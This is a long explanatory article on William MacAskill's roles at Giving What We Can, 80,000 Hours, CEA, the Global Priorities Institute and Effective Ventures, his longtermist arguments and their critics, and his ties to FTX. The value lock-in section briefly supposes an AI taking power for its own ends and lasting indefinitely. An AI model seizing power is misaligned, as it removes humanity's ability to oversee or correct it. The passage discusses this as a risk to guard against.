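# William MacAskill's institutional roles, from Giving What We Can to Forethought

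## The organisations MacAskill co-founded and how they were run, 2009 to 2019

William MacAskill is a Scottish moral philosopher and one of the originators of effective altruism (EA), the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most, and the movement built around it. He wrote his Oxford doctorate on how to decide when unsure which moral view is right, and later became an associate professor of philosophy there. The *Press* page of his website lists three nonprofits he co-founded: Giving What We Can (GWWC) in 2009, 80,000 Hours in 2011 and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2012. He has since left the Oxford post and is a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can.

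Two legal terms help explain who answered to whom in these organisations. A trustee is a member of the board legally responsible for a charity. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that lends its legal status, accounts and administration to projects that are not separate legal entities. CEA began as the legal umbrella for the other two organisations, and MacAskill was one of its trustees.

EA asks for no fixed sacrifice. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), MacAskill divides it into a research project (working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources) and a practical one (acting on the findings). He deliberately left sacrifice out of the definition. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted no sacrifice clause and 12.5% wanted one. MacAskill also cites experience at GWWC, where recruiters found that presenting its pledge as an opportunity worked much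 better than presenting it as an obligation.

### Giving What We Can

The pledge was Toby Ord's idea. In 2009 Ord, an Oxford philosopher influenced by the ethicist Peter Singer, decided to give a large part of his income to cost-effective charities. Friends and colleagues were interested in doing the same, and he worked with MacAskill to set up a society, Giving What We Can. The organisation dates its launch to November 2009, while the University of Oxford (2022) gives December. The earlier date looks right, since the public list of members dates the first signatures, including MacAskill's, to November. The society had 23 founding members. Within a year it had 64, who had together pledged $21 million. Volunteers ran it until the summer of 2012.

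Pledging now starts with Giving What We Can's online form, *Pledge to give*. Signers enter their employment status, choose between the lifetime 10% Pledge and a Trial Pledge of at least 1% for a limited period, and open an account. They can also pledge a percentage of their wealth, and then owe whichever amount is greater that year. Someone who earns $60,000, owns $400,000 and has pledged 10% of income and 1% of wealth would owe $6,000, since 1% of their wealth is $4,000. Signers then sign a short promise to give the money, until retirement, to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others".

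Signing the pledge does not transfer any money. Giving What We Can (GWWC) explains in *The 10% Pledge* that pledgers choose the charities, give through its donation platform or directly, and record their gifts on a personal dashboard. GWWC recommends charities but does not require pledgers to choose them. The pledge is not legally binding, and members can resign by filling in a form. Until 2014 it committed members to fighting poverty in developing countries. Around the end of that year, GWWC opened it to all causes, despite objections from people who feared that the change would dilute what the society stood for.

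According to Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers*, 11,476 people from 122 countries have made the lifetime commitment, and another 1,819 have an active Trial Pledge. About 1,100 people took the 10% Pledge in 2025, and Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) sets a target of roughly 1,500 for 2026.

Membership figures overstate what the organisation achieves, because some of these people would have given anyway. GWWC's researchers therefore estimate a "giving multiplier", which Giving What We Can's *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work* defines as the dollars it causes to go to highly effective charities for each dollar spent on running it. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) describes the method. Using the gifts in GWWC's database, and surveys to allow for gifts that pledgers never record,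 the researchers project that an average pledger will give about $100,000 between signing and retiring. They then discount gifts far in the future and exclude both gifts to charities they do not count as highly effective and gifts that surveys suggest pledgers would have made without GWWC. This leaves about $15,000 per pledge.

Whitfield (2026), in *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, estimates that GWWC caused $16 million of effective giving in 2025 at a cost of $2.3 million, a multiplier of 7. The multiplier had been 30 for 2020–2022 and 6 for 2023–2024, a fall that Whitfield attributes largely to costs growing faster than pledges. The 2025 figure is a self-assessment and relies on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done. When Whitfield set every assumption for 2023–2024 to the value a reasonable sceptic might choose, the multiplier dropped to 0.9, slightly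 worse than giving the running costs directly to the charities, though Whitfield thinks it very unlikely that all the assumptions err in the same direction. The multiplier also treats all approved charities as equally good, so it overstates the result for a donor who thinks one cause matters far more than the others. An outside evaluation, *GWWC's giving multiplier*, estimates about 13 for 2025, with high uncertainty, but that is a forecast of what an extra dollar would achieve, whereas GWWC's figure is an average over money already spent.

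The weakest point is retention. Only about 30% of pledgers were still recording donations five years after they began, and surveys of those who had stopped recording gave little evidence that most were still giving. The 2025 evaluation found that people drop out faster than the earlier one had assumed. People often don't keep the lifetime pledge, and the $15,000 estimate already allows for that.

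### 80,000 Hours

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours to give advice on careers instead of donations. It soft-launched in February 2011 and was still called High Impact Careers that October. It then took its present name from the number of hours in a typical working life. It is free to readers and asks for no pledge. It publishes research on careers and global problems, has run a podcast since 2017, and offers one-to-one advice, mainly for graduates aged 20 to 40. Its advisers compare problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they are. They compare careers by how much good a person could do soon, how well the job prepares that person to do good later, and personal fit.

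The early advice relied throughout on an idea called replaceability. If a charity would otherwise have hired a nearly identical candidate, the person who takes the job adds only the difference between the two, however much good the job does. This reasoning supported "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary, because the other applicant for a job at a bank, for example, would probably not have given the money away.

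Earning to give was also a reason to keep 80,000 Hours apart from GWWC. In 2016, MacAskill recalled that the founders had worried the idea would make 80,000 Hours much more controversial than the pledge, so they wanted to keep the two messages separate. They also thought that people looking for ethical career advice were a different audience from people looking to donate, and that each team would work better if it ran only one project.

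In July 2015 MacAskill wrote on the 80,000 Hours blog that only a small proportion of people should earn to give over the long term, and the organisation's advice came to put more weight on direct work in research, policy and nonprofits. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus more on AGI, and it now considers problems arising from AI the most pressing. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which had given it more than $20 million by 2025.

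### One charity and a vote on its name

In 2011 both groups wanted to hire staff, which required a legal entity. MacAskill, then managing director of GWWC, was pushing for this, and Michelle Hutchinson and Holly Morgan were to be the first staff. Around August the two groups decided to incorporate as one charity under an umbrella name. According to his *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014), the working title was High Impact Alliance.

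They also had no good word for the sort of person they were trying to recruit, and usually used the tongue-in-cheek "super-hardcore do-gooder". The directors decided to settle both questions with a vote. One of them sorted the suggested words into three groups: the person or outlook (altruist, utilitarian, philanthropist), a qualifier (rational, optimal, effective) and a type of body (alliance, institute, centre). Colleagues combined these words into names, and the final shortlist of fifteen included the Rational Altruist Community, the Evidence-based Charity Association and the Effective Utilitarian Community.

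"Centre for Effective Altruism" won the vote on a name by a clear margin. MacAskill had been arguing for "effective altruism" and Hutchinson for "rational altruism", though nobody felt strongly. MacAskill lists the same 17 voters in both of his published accounts, but he dates the vote to 5 December 2011 in the 2014 post and to 3 December in the 2019 chapter. The founders meant the name for a purely legal entity with no public presence. MacAskill thought the idea was too abstract to catch on, and he credits Singer's 2013 TED talk with establishing the term.

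The movement got its name from the Oxford vote, but the words had been used before. Readers of the 2014 post pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had used "effective altruist" in 2007, and that a contributor called Anand had created an "EffectiveAltruism" page on the wiki of SL4, a futurist mailing list, in January 2003. Yudkowsky replied that a single use in 2007 hardly amounted to coining the term.

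MacAskill was now running GWWC and had the title of president of 80,000 Hours, although the biography on his website mentions only that he co-founded the latter. He was also a founding trustee of the new charity, a seat he kept for more than a decade according to Longterm Wiki's *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*. The trusteeship carried the most formal power because the charity had no chief executive above its projects until late 2022 and, as *Announcing interim CEOs of EVF* explains, project leaders reported directly to the board.

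### The 2016 reorganisation

By the end of 2015 the charity had five largely autonomous teams: GWWC, 80,000 Hours, Effective Altruism Outreach, the Global Priorities Project (a policy and research group run with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute) and a central team that handled shared operations. MacAskill called this the federal model. He announced its end in a post that the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Blog* dates to 23 July 2016.

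The model made sense at first because separate teams could try different approaches, speak to different audiences and attract donors who cared about only one project. But as "effective altruism" caught on, outsiders treated CEA as a single organisation whatever its founders intended. Money had also become easier to raise, so fundraising was no longer a good reason to keep the teams separate. Teams had begun to duplicate each other's work. GWWC and Effective Altruism Outreach were both trying to build up local groups, which confused staff, donors and the groups' own members. Decisions that affected everyone went to a committee of the team leaders, a process MacAskill described as slow, bureaucratic and needlessly complicated.

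Four of the five teams merged under one management. 80,000 Hours stayed out because it was the most independent and did not overlap with the rest, but CEA remained its fiscal sponsor. GWWC kept its pledge and website but lost its separate staff. It also stopped compiling its own list of global health charities and instead passed on the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose research it had largely been relying on. The merged CEA had one division for the EA community and another for special projects, which covered policy, theoretical research, and advice to wealthy donors. Hutchinson stopped running GWWC to help set up a planned institute at Oxford.

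MacAskill became chief executive while remaining a trustee, so he sat on the board to which he answered, which the announcement mentions only in passing. The reasons he gave were partly about timing, as publicity for his book *Doing Good Better* was dying down and he had renegotiated his university contract to do much less teaching. He had also worked with each of the teams for years, and he reported that their leaders were keen to unite.

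One reader asked whether CEA should pick a few core competencies and leave the rest to others. MacAskill answered that he worried a lot about how many things CEA was doing, and thought the merger was a good step towards focus. Seven months later, CEA announced in *CEA's strategic update for February 2017* (2017) that its special projects division had run its course and that it would concentrate on the EA community.

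### Five leaders in four years

MacAskill's term as chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ended in October 2017, about fifteen months after it began. Tara Mac Aulay, the chief operating officer, replaced him, and he became president. He explained in its *CEA update October 2017* (2017) that the new titles largely matched what the two were already doing. He had been representing EA to academics, journalists and rich donors, while Mac Aulay had been setting strategy and managing the team "for many months", so he ran CEA day to day for only part of his term.

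Larissa Hesketh-Rowe succeeded Mac Aulay as CEO in May 2018, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Larissa Hesketh-Rowe is the new CEO of CEA*, and held the post for nine months. The Centre's *Announcing a change of leadership at CEA* reported in February 2019 that she had agreed to step down after consultation with management, the UK trustees and the separate US board. Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, sat on the US board for a time. Max Dalton filled in as CEO. The trustees formed a five-member search committee that included MacAskill, according to the Centre's *CEA update, March 2019*. In October the trustees gave Dalton the job permanently.

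Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later published a critical account of these years, *Mistakes we've made*, which counts five chief executives or executive directors between 2016 and 2019. The announcements from July 2016 onwards name only four, so the fifth is presumably whoever led the smaller umbrella organisation before MacAskill took over. Each change of leader brought a new view of what CEA was for. The staff also concede that the board did not always give incoming leaders, or the transitions, as much oversight or guidance as would have helped. The 2019 search was CEA's first in-depth search with the trustees involved throughout.

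They add that CEA took on too much. At the start of 2019 it had 20 staff and at least ten sizeable projects, including conferences, an online forum, two grant programmes and GWWC. Some of the results were poor. In 2016 staff promoted a conference with fake deadlines and emails sent in the names of people who had not checked them. CEA now calls these messages dishonest. Between 2017 and 2019 a grants programme kept such bad records and paid so slowly that some recipients got into financial difficulty.

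The account does not divide the blame among individuals, and most of the period came after MacAskill handed over management. But he was a trustee throughout, so the criticism of the board applies to him, unlike the criticism of later managers.

### CEA and Effective Ventures

After 2016, "CEA" could mean either the registered charity, with its trustees, or the community-building organisation within it. MacAskill used both meanings in his announcement, asking readers to regard 80,000 Hours as separate from CEA while noting that CEA would still be its fiscal sponsor. The two became more distinct in 2020, when GWWC got its own director again and began reporting directly to the board rather than to the head of CEA.

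In 2022 the charity changed its name to Effective Ventures (EV), keeping its registration number, and "CEA" came to mean only the community-building organisation, one of the projects EV hosted. As chief executive of CEA in 2016, MacAskill ran a merged team inside the charity. His role as a trustee of CEA was on the board of the whole charity, which was legally responsible for 80,000 Hours and GWWC as well. He still held that seat when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

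## Oxford research and the case for longtermism

### The Global Priorities Institute

In *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (2016), MacAskill announced the merger of CEA's teams and described a planned "Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism". Its researchers would study theoretical questions about how to do the most good, drawing mainly on philosophy and economics, and publish in academic journals. He hoped to help make EA an academic research field. The philosopher Hilary Greaves was to be research director and Michelle Hutchinson operations director. They aimed to open it in October 2017 if they could get the grants.

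The Centre for Effective Altruism listed the institute's launch among its key projects for 2017, but it opened in 2018, as the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). The new name dropped the reference to EA, though the purpose hardly changed. GPI describes its mission as addressing unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, "where good is understood in impartial terms". It also tried to interest other academics in these questions through 20 workshops, two lecture series and a summer fellowship. It later added psychology to its subjects.

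Greaves was the founding director of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). The economist Eva Vivalt later took leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute, as Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. MacAskill co-founded GPI, worked there as a research fellow and chaired its advisory board. He was also an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford from 2015 to 2024. None of these posts put him in charge of the institute. An advisory board has no legal responsibility for the body it advises, so its chair has less formal power than a charity trustee.

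Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave GPI about £2.4 million for running costs in two of its grants, made through Effective Ventures and the university. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a reason on its website, which still hosts its research agendas and a long list of publications. The list includes the best-known defence of longtermism and several attacks on longtermism by GPI's own staff.

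### The case for strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities of our time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the more demanding claim that the most important feature of anything people do now is its effect on the far future. They define the far future as everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years from now.

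Their exact thesis has two parts, both about the most important decisions people face today. First, an option cannot come close to being the best overall unless it also comes close to being the best for the far future. Second, any option that comes close to being the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They have in mind decisions about how a society or an individual should spend money when free to choose any cause, and about which career to pursue. They judge options by the information available at the time, not by how things turn out.

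Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for the good that money can do soon. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then argue that the future will, in expectation, contain a vast number of lives, and that some things people can do now would predictably make it better. If both premises hold, the best options for improving the far future could do many times more good than bednets.

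"The Case for Strong Longtermism" gives three estimates of the number of future lives. The lowest is 10¹⁴, which is ten billion people a century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species. The middle estimate is 10¹⁸ and the main one is 10²⁴. The main estimate is so high because it is an average over possible futures, and the largest futures dominate the average. Someone who expects 10¹⁴ lives but gives a 1% chance to a future with a trillion people a century for 100 million years should raise their average a hundredfold. Including the possibility of settling other planets or of conscious software would raise it much further.

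The effects of an action may fade or become unpredictable long before the far future, which casts doubt on the premise that we can improve it. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the idea of a persistent state, a condition the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it got there. Extinction is the clearest example. If an action changes the chance of ending up in a better persistent state instead of a worse one, its expected effects do not fade.

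Greaves and MacAskill use asteroid detection as an example. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid at least 10 km wide will hit Earth in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would let people cut this risk by 5%, by deflecting the asteroid or stockpiling food. Multiplying these three numbers gives a 1 in 300 billion reduction in the risk of extinction. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by about 3 in 10¹⁹. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $100 would save about 300,000 lives in expectation. If it holds 10¹⁴, $100 would save 0.00003 lives, about a thousandth of what the same money achieves when spent on bednets.

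Greaves and MacAskill make similar calculations for other projects. Their results, in expected lives saved per $100, are:

| Project | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
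| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, AI is the only project still open to donors that does more good per dollar than bednets, and its figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is cautious compared with the 5% median in a survey of AI researchers. They also assume, based only on their own judgement, that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for this, but think it would be unreasonable to choose numbers low enough to favour bednets.

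Greaves and MacAskill also name the treatment of tiny probabilities as one of the weakest points in their case. Someone might have to choose between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but many people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill reply that rules which avoid such gambles also have odd implications, and that for a whole society the probabilities are not so small. By their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI risk has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. For a single donor giving $10,000, the chance might be one in ten billion, and they admit that the case is then less clear.

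Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral rule stands in the way. They need this separate argument because an option could have the best results without anyone having a duty to choose it. They deny that this duty would justify atrocities for the sake of the future. Some philosophers would object to an earlier step because, as a review in City Journal points out, they think ethics is more about actions, intentions and character than about ranking states of the world. Greaves and MacAskill reply that anyone who holds such a view still has to explain why minor rules give way when a huge amount is at stake.

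### What We Owe the Future

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, made the case for longtermism to general readers. It defends the weaker claim that the long-term future is *a* key priority. Baggini, in *Save the Children's Children*, quotes its three premises: "Future people count. There could be a lot of them", and we can improve their lives. The first means that people matter no less for being born later. The second rests on how long humanity might last. The argument depends most on the third, which takes up most of the book.

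MacAskill distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to ensure survival by preventing extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. The other is trajectory change, which makes a lasting difference to how good the future is if humanity survives. Roughly, ensuring survival increases the quantity of future life, while trajectory change improves its quality. Ensuring survival is only worthwhile for the long term if the future is likely to be good. MacAskill thinks it probably will be, partly because people often pursue good things for their own sake but seldom bad things.

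MacAskill compares long-term changes by their significance, persistence and contingency, a framework he also set out with Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder in a 2022 technical report for GPI. The significance of a state of affairs is the average value it adds for each year it holds. Its persistence is how long it lasts once an action has brought it about. Its contingency is the share of that time during which it would not have held without the action. Multiplying the three gives the value of the action.

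MacAskill's main historical case is the abolition of slavery. Its significance is enormous and it has lasted, so the dispute is about contingency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that abolition lasts 1,000 years, and that without the abolitionists it would have come 200 years later and ended at the same time. Its contingency is 20%, and the campaigners deserve credit for 200 years without slavery. If slavery would otherwise have continued throughout, contingency is 100% and they deserve credit for all 1,000 years. MacAskill argues that neither economics nor moral progress made abolition inevitable, and that if history were rerun, the world might end up with very different values.

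This is why he worries about value lock-in, an event after which a single set of values persists for an extremely long time. He thinks AGI is the technology most likely to cause it. Greaves and MacAskill had described in their paper how this could happen. A dictator whose country was first to build AI far beyond human ability might use it to dominate the world, with AI police to prevent rebellion and an AI army that would never stage a coup. Before dying, the dictator could hand power to an AI with the same goals. Software does not age and is easy to copy, so such a regime could last as long as civilisation. An AI that took power for its own ends could last just as long.

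MacAskill concludes that the present is an unusually good time to influence values, because they are still changing and ideas can spread around the world. Romans could not easily reach Han China, as Prospect's review recounts, and people spread across distant planets might lose touch again. AI was one of several subjects in his 2022 book, alongside engineered pandemics, great-power war, climate change and economic stagnation. His advice on AGI was tentative, and where the right action was unclear, he recommended learning more and keeping options open.

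### Does the case depend on population ethics?

In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review for the *Boston Review*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya objected to how MacAskill counts future lives. In his example, humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present population, so about 8 trillion more people will live. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves 8 million lives on average, so by this arithmetic it is better than saving a million people today.

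The calculation assumes that it is good for more happy people to exist. Many people think instead that improving people's lives is good but creating happy people is neutral, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. If this view is right, it is no loss in itself that trillions of people would never be born, and the case for preventing extinction rests only on the interests of people who will exist anyway. Setiya thinks this still leaves good reasons to guard against pandemics, nuclear war and value lock-in, but that these reasons are much closer to common sense than MacAskill's.

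One reply is that neutrality has problems too. If having a child with a good life and having a child with an even better life are each exactly as good as having no child, then the two lives must be equally good, which they are not. A defender of neutrality can say that existing and never existing are not comparable in this way, but then has to explain how to weigh choices that affect both how many people live and how well they live. *Puzzles for everyone*, a direct response to Setiya, argues that every view in population ethics has unwelcome implications, so pointing to one does not refute a view. It adds that MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of well-being. These arguments show that neutrality is not a safe default, but they don't refute it.

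A better reply uses the distinction between survival and trajectory change. Greaves and MacAskill point out that if a large population will exist either way, it matters on most views whether its members live well or under a permanent tyranny. The exceptions are views on which futures containing different people cannot be compared at all. Those views are hard to accept. Climate policies also affect who will be born, so these views imply that a far hotter world is no worse for the generations who would live in it.

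So Setiya's objection changes what longtermists should work on, but it does not defeat longtermism. If neutrality is right, the asteroid and pandemic figures in the table lose nearly all their value, since they count lives that would otherwise never exist, while preventing a bad AI lock-in keeps its value. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, also disputes the common assumption, which he attributes to Setiya among others, that rejecting the total view or some other controversial premise is enough to escape longtermism.

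### Can anyone predict or cause very long-run effects?

In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at GPI, accepts for the sake of argument that the far future matters enormously. He asks how many decisions this should settle, and gives three reasons to think there are few.

Thorstad calls the first reason rapid diminution: for most actions, the chance of a long-term effect falls quickly as the size of the effect grows, so huge effects add little to the action's expected value. The evidence comes from economists who study whether historical events had lasting effects. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, yet half a century later the worst-hit areas did not differ measurably from the others in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some events do seem to have had lasting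 effects, such as the African slave trade, which may have reduced trust in the regions it hit hardest. But researchers dispute many of these findings, and most of the events also had immediate effects of similar importance.

Thorstad next argues that good and bad possibilities tend to cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage shaped Western history, but historians still cannot say whether the result was good or bad. The few tests of forecasts even 20 or 30 years ahead have had mixed results, and longtermists need forecasts over centuries. Greaves and MacAskill raise a similar worry themselves, that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have backed the violent spread of Christianity and never thought of promoting science.

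The last reason is that people can choose only among options they know about. Treating some particular group of children for blindness might transform the world's future, but no donor could identify that group.

The best reply is that strong longtermism doesn't require most actions to have large long-run effects. Greaves and MacAskill make their claim about a few important decisions, and each of those needs only one known option with a large expected effect. Somebody with $100 to give can find organisations that work on asteroids, pandemics or AI. The evidence from bombed cities has little bearing on extinction, because there is no recovery from it. Good and bad effects don't obviously cancel for AI safety research either, unless the research is as likely to make AI more dangerous as safer. If none of today's options is good enough, donors can pay for research to find better ones, or invest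 the money until one appears.

Thorstad accepts much of this for the asteroid survey that the US Congress funded in the 1990s, which he thinks largely avoids all three problems. He estimates that it cost about $7 per expected life saved even if the future holds only 10¹³ lives. That figure looks too low. He assumes that an asteroid over 1 km wide hits Earth once every 6,000 centuries, with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. The survey's $70 million would then save about 1,700 expected lives over a century, at roughly $42,000 each, ten times the cost of saving a life with bednets. With 10¹⁸ future lives, the cost falls to about 42 cents, so his concession holds only if the future is large.

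Thorstad also notes that other dangers could make the future much smaller. If every century carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. At ten billion lives a century, that is around 10¹¹ lives, a thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. The larger estimates hold only if there is a good chance that the risk falls to a very low level and stays there.

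His doubts about prediction are most serious for trajectory change, the part of longtermism that best survives Setiya's objection. Extinction is permanent, but the claim that AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years depends on an argument about what future technology will make possible, with no historical case to test it against. It is also harder to know which values to promote than to know that an asteroid impact would be bad.

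Greaves and Tarsney have since addressed the scope of longtermism in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, which distinguishes the minimal form that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one. The paper does not settle which is more plausible. Thorstad's objections count mainly against the expansive form.

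## FTX, Effective Ventures and MacAskill's departure from the board

Sam Bankman-Fried ran Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm he co-founded in 2017, and FTX, an exchange he founded in 2019 where customers could trade and store cryptocurrency. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A year later, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.

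### MacAskill's ties to Bankman-Fried

MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried met in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), MacAskill persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried applied the same idea on a larger scale with Alameda, which he started with Tara Mac Aulay, MacAskill's successor as chief executive of CEA. They planned to donate half of its profits to EA causes.

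By early 2018 Bankman-Fried also had a seat on the board of CEA's US charity. MacAskill recalls in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that he asked an Alameda investor in 2018 whether Bankman-Fried should lose the seat, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee then suggested that Bankman-Fried leave, partly because he brought no special skills and partly because CEA now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him. He agreed to step down in mid-2019, when CEA began to reform the board. TIME describes a less routine exit. It reports that senior figures in EA were debating his place on the board by the end of 2018. One person told the magazine that MacAskill helped conduct an internal CEA investigation relating to Alameda in 2019, though MacAskill does not mention one.

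The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that Bankman-Fried financed, brought him and MacAskill closer. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher and trustee of Effective Ventures (EV), ran the fund, and MacAskill, also an EV trustee, was an unpaid adviser. TIME reports that the fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes in less than nine months of 2022. About $33 million of this went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, where he sat on the advisory board; $13.9 million to CEA, which EV housed; and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute.

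MacAskill also helped Bankman-Fried's reputation. He said publicly that Bankman-Fried planned to give away 99% of his wealth, and praised him for driving a Corolla. He had visited the luxury complex in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried shared a $30 million penthouse with nine others. An FTX executive told him that the complex was almost the only place with enough security and space for staff, and he believed it. He now writes that he hates having helped improve Bankman-Fried's reputation.

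When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill texted him to offer an introduction to Bankman-Fried. MacAskill knew Musk because Musk had pledged to donate at least half of his fortune, which would have come to over $100 billion. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied "Very much so!" He later explained that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment, which would leave him more to give away. MacAskill said he had only wanted to put the two in touch, although he had also vouched for Bankman-Fried.

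### What former Alameda staff told him

In April 2018 Mac Aulay and the rest of Alameda's managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned. He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees. In a document they had prepared for the meeting, which TIME reviewed, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They also wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain."

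TIME reports, citing emails and interviews with four people who knew of the conversations, that at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Its sources, most of them anonymous, said MacAskill and Beckstead repeatedly heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had inappropriate relationships with subordinates, rejected standard business controls and had been caught lying. In one email, a senior figure in EA wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor".

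MacAskill agrees that former staff complained to him, but he remembers the complaints being about how Bankman-Fried ran the company. They called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management and bad at handling conflict, and said he wanted to double down when he should have accepted a lower return. MacAskill believed them at the time and expected Alameda to fail.

MacAskill gives several reasons why he later stopped worrying. The investor closest to the dispute kept money in Alameda, though less than before. Alameda and FTX then became hugely successful and attracted well-known venture capital firms, so it seemed that either the critics had been wrong or Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of the critics also changed their minds, and during 2022 former Alameda staff and investors advised the Future Fund, took its grants or kept large parts of their savings on FTX. Several people who had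 left or cut their investment in 2018 checked a draft of MacAskill's account and told him it was accurate.

Both accounts have unhappy former staff speaking to MacAskill, and in neither did anyone warn him of a specific crime or foresee a fraud on this scale. They conflict on these points:

| | TIME's sources | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| When he heard | Warnings began in the weeks before the April 2018 confrontation | He heard about the dispute only afterwards |
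| What he heard | Lying and unethical conduct, as well as poor controls | Recklessness and bad management |
| Whose side he took | Bankman-Fried's | Neither, though he was in closer touch with those who left |
| A tense conversation with a former Alameda employee | He "basically threatened" Mac Aulay | It was heated, but he did not mean to intimidate and remembers it as being about something else |

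The claim about a threat comes from Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and a close friend of Mac Aulay. Bouscal was with Mac Aulay in Stockholm airport during the phone call, but the account is Bouscal's impression of it. MacAskill says he later contacted the person concerned and that they did not think he had been trying to intimidate them.

TIME's version of what MacAskill heard is more likely to be complete. The managers' document accused Bankman-Fried of lying, and someone in close touch with the people who left would probably have heard about the accusation. Still, ethics may not have been their main complaint. Some readers of MacAskill's account thought the managers had left because Bankman-Fried would not tell investors about $4 million that Alameda had misplaced, but a participant in the walkout checked the agenda for the buyout meeting and did not find this issue on it.

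Ben West, who quit Alameda in 2018 after about three months, also gives a mixed picture in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023). West thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive and agreed that Alameda's accounts were poor. TIME had quoted someone who said that Bankman-Fried threatened to destroy critics, but West's experience was quite different. Bankman-Fried let West warn job candidates against joining, and Alameda paid West for shares it had never formally promised.

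MacAskill's reasons for changing his mind are weaker than he suggests. Alameda's success refuted the prediction that it would fail, but did not show that Bankman-Fried was honest. The critics' return did not prove much either, since, as one reader pointed out, staying close to FTX kept them close to its money. Some people in EA were still worried in late 2021. One of them had put the yearly risk that FTX would lose customers' funds at 10%, but was thinking of hacks and bad investments rather than fraud, and halved the estimate in March 2022. That month, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of FTX defaulting on customers' funds within the year at 1.3%. MacAskill had grounds to doubt Bankman-Fried's character, but hardly anyone predicted what happened.

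### Recusal and the plan to leave

MacAskill resigned from the Future Fund in November 2022, along with its staff. On 19 November, EV's UK charity reported FTX's collapse to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) records that the other trustees excluded the two with ties to FTX, MacAskill and Beckstead, from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy.

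MacAskill's conflict of interest over FTX affected much of the EV board's agenda, whereas a trustee with a conflict over one grant can usually sit out that item and vote on the rest. The charity did not know how much FTX money it would have to return or who might sue it, and decisions about budgets, staff and publicity depended on both. MacAskill therefore had to withdraw from many decisions that were not directly about FTX, and EV could not share its legal advice with him. He remained a trustee but could do little of the work, at a time when the board was meeting twice a week.

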